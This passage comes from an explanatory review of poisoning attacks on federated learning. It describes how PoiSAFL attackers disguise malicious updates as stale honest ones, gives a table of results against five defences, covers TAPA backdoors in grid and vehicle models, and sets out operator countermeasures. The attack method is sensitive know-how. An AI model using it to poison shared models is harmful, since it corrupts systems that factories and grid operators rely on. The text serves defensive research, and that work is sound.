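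The attackers first train a model to get as many answers wrong as possible. They then train each poisoned model partly to imitate this one and partly to give correct answers, until its loss is at most 2.5 times that of a very late honest model. They scale the poisoned model so that it is closer to the shared model than the late one is. The poisoned models therefore look no more unusual than the updates the server has to accept from slow devices. The attackers don't need to see other participants' models, because they can use an old model from one of their own fast devices as the late one.

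Pang and colleagues tested this with 60 participants, 20 percent of them malicious. The table shows their results for photographs of traffic signs with non-IID data. The last three columns give the loss of accuracy in percentage points, and the last column covers attackers who knew the type of defence.

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Label flipping | PoiSAFL | PoiSAFL, defence known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
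| Median | 85.4% | 3.2 | 17.4 | 59.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 85.1% | 2.4 | 18.6 | 65.1 |
| Length limit | 81.6% | 0.4 | 11.6 | 65.8 |
| AFLGuard | 85.0% | 0.2 | 8.2 | 49.3 |
| Sageflow | 85.7% | 0.4 | 14.6 | 78.2 |

AFLGuard and Sageflow are defences for asynchronous federations and rely on trusted data. Knowing the defence helped these attackers much more than it helped those of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr. Without that knowledge, these attackers had to disguise their models against every kind of check at once, rather than only the checks the defence used.

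Part of PoiSAFL's strength comes from how often its attackers take part. Honest devices needed between one and six time units for each update, while all 12 attackers sent one every time unit. The 48 honest devices would together send about 19 updates per time unit, so the attackers supplied nearly 40 percent of the updates despite being only 20 percent of the participants. In the competing attacks, such as label flipping, corrupted devices kept their ordinary speed, so the comparison reflects both better disguise and more frequent participation.

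The damage grew as Pang and colleagues allowed staler updates, which fits the idea that late honest updates make malicious ones harder to detect. None of the eight defences they tested used clustering, so the effect on clustering defences remains an inference from how those methods work. A targeted attacker could try to hide in the same way, but PoiSAFL doesn't show whether a backdoor would survive the changes needed to hide it.

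### What an operator can check

A factory or grid operator usually has a list of its devices and can refuse all others. *SecureDyn-FL* (2026), a design for intrusion detection on connected devices, requires each device to register with a trusted auditor, which gives it an identity linked to its network hardware and rejects duplicates. The device and the auditor then authenticate each other with shared keys. Besides authenticating devices, the auditor clusters their updates and tracks how each device's updates change over time.

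Xiao and colleagues didn't test authentication, but their results suggest that excluding fake devices would lower the attackers' share of selected models from 27 to 11 percent when 10 percent of devices are corrupted. Authentication doesn't stop an attacker who controls a genuine device, though. Zhang and Sikdar assume that attackers take over existing nodes through phishing, stolen credentials or compromised software, so the nodes used in TAPA would pass an identity check.

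An operator who knows the hardware can also check how quickly each device responds. PoiSAFL's attackers send updates as often as the fastest devices, which would be suspicious from a slow controller. Under TAPA, local training took about 120 seconds on a corrupted node, compared with 30 seconds on an honest one. Pang and colleagues suggest that the server randomly select some of the updates at each level of staleness, so that fast devices can't dominate. They didn't test this, and they warn that it could reduce accuracy when nobody is attacking.

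Physical measurements offer a check that doesn't depend on the updates. Each voltage signal in Zhang and Sikdar's data covers two cycles of the mains frequency, so a third harmonic completes six. A device can calculate the strength of that component and raise an alarm if it is high but the model classifies the signal as a transient. In the vehicle example, a receiver could compare the position in a message with the direction the radio signal came from. A message that gives its position as (0, 0) but arrives from a different direction would be suspicious even if nobody knew about the backdoor.

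But such checks work best where a learned model is least necessary. If a simple formula could identify every disturbance, the operator wouldn't need federated learning. The checks also need a measurement the attacker can't falsify, so a second sensor on the same compromised device may add little. Neither Zhang and Sikdar nor Demir and colleagues included such physical checks in their experiments.

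A server could also test each participant's model on trusted signals before using it. Zhang and Sikdar propose this as future work and suggest generating artificial test signals if real ones are unavailable, but they note that an already poisoned shared model would produce misleading signals. Loss-based clustering and FLTrust also use trusted data, but other researchers have tested them mostly on ordinary image collections.

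An operator who discovers that the shared model is poisoned can return to an earlier copy. It is easier for a plant operator than for a phone service to stop using the model, switch to manual control and make sure that every device installs the old version. Choosing a copy from before the attack is hard, because visible errors can appear many rounds after the poisoning starts. With three corrupted nodes, TAPA caused its first visible errors around round 20 when the server selected six nodes, and around round 35 when it selected all ten. Going back ten rounds from the first error would therefore restore a model that already contained many poisoned updates.

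The operator also has to remove the corrupted devices, or they will poison the restored model again. None of the experiments in this section tested restoring a model, so they give no estimate of how many rounds an operator would have to undo or how much learning from honest devices would be lost.
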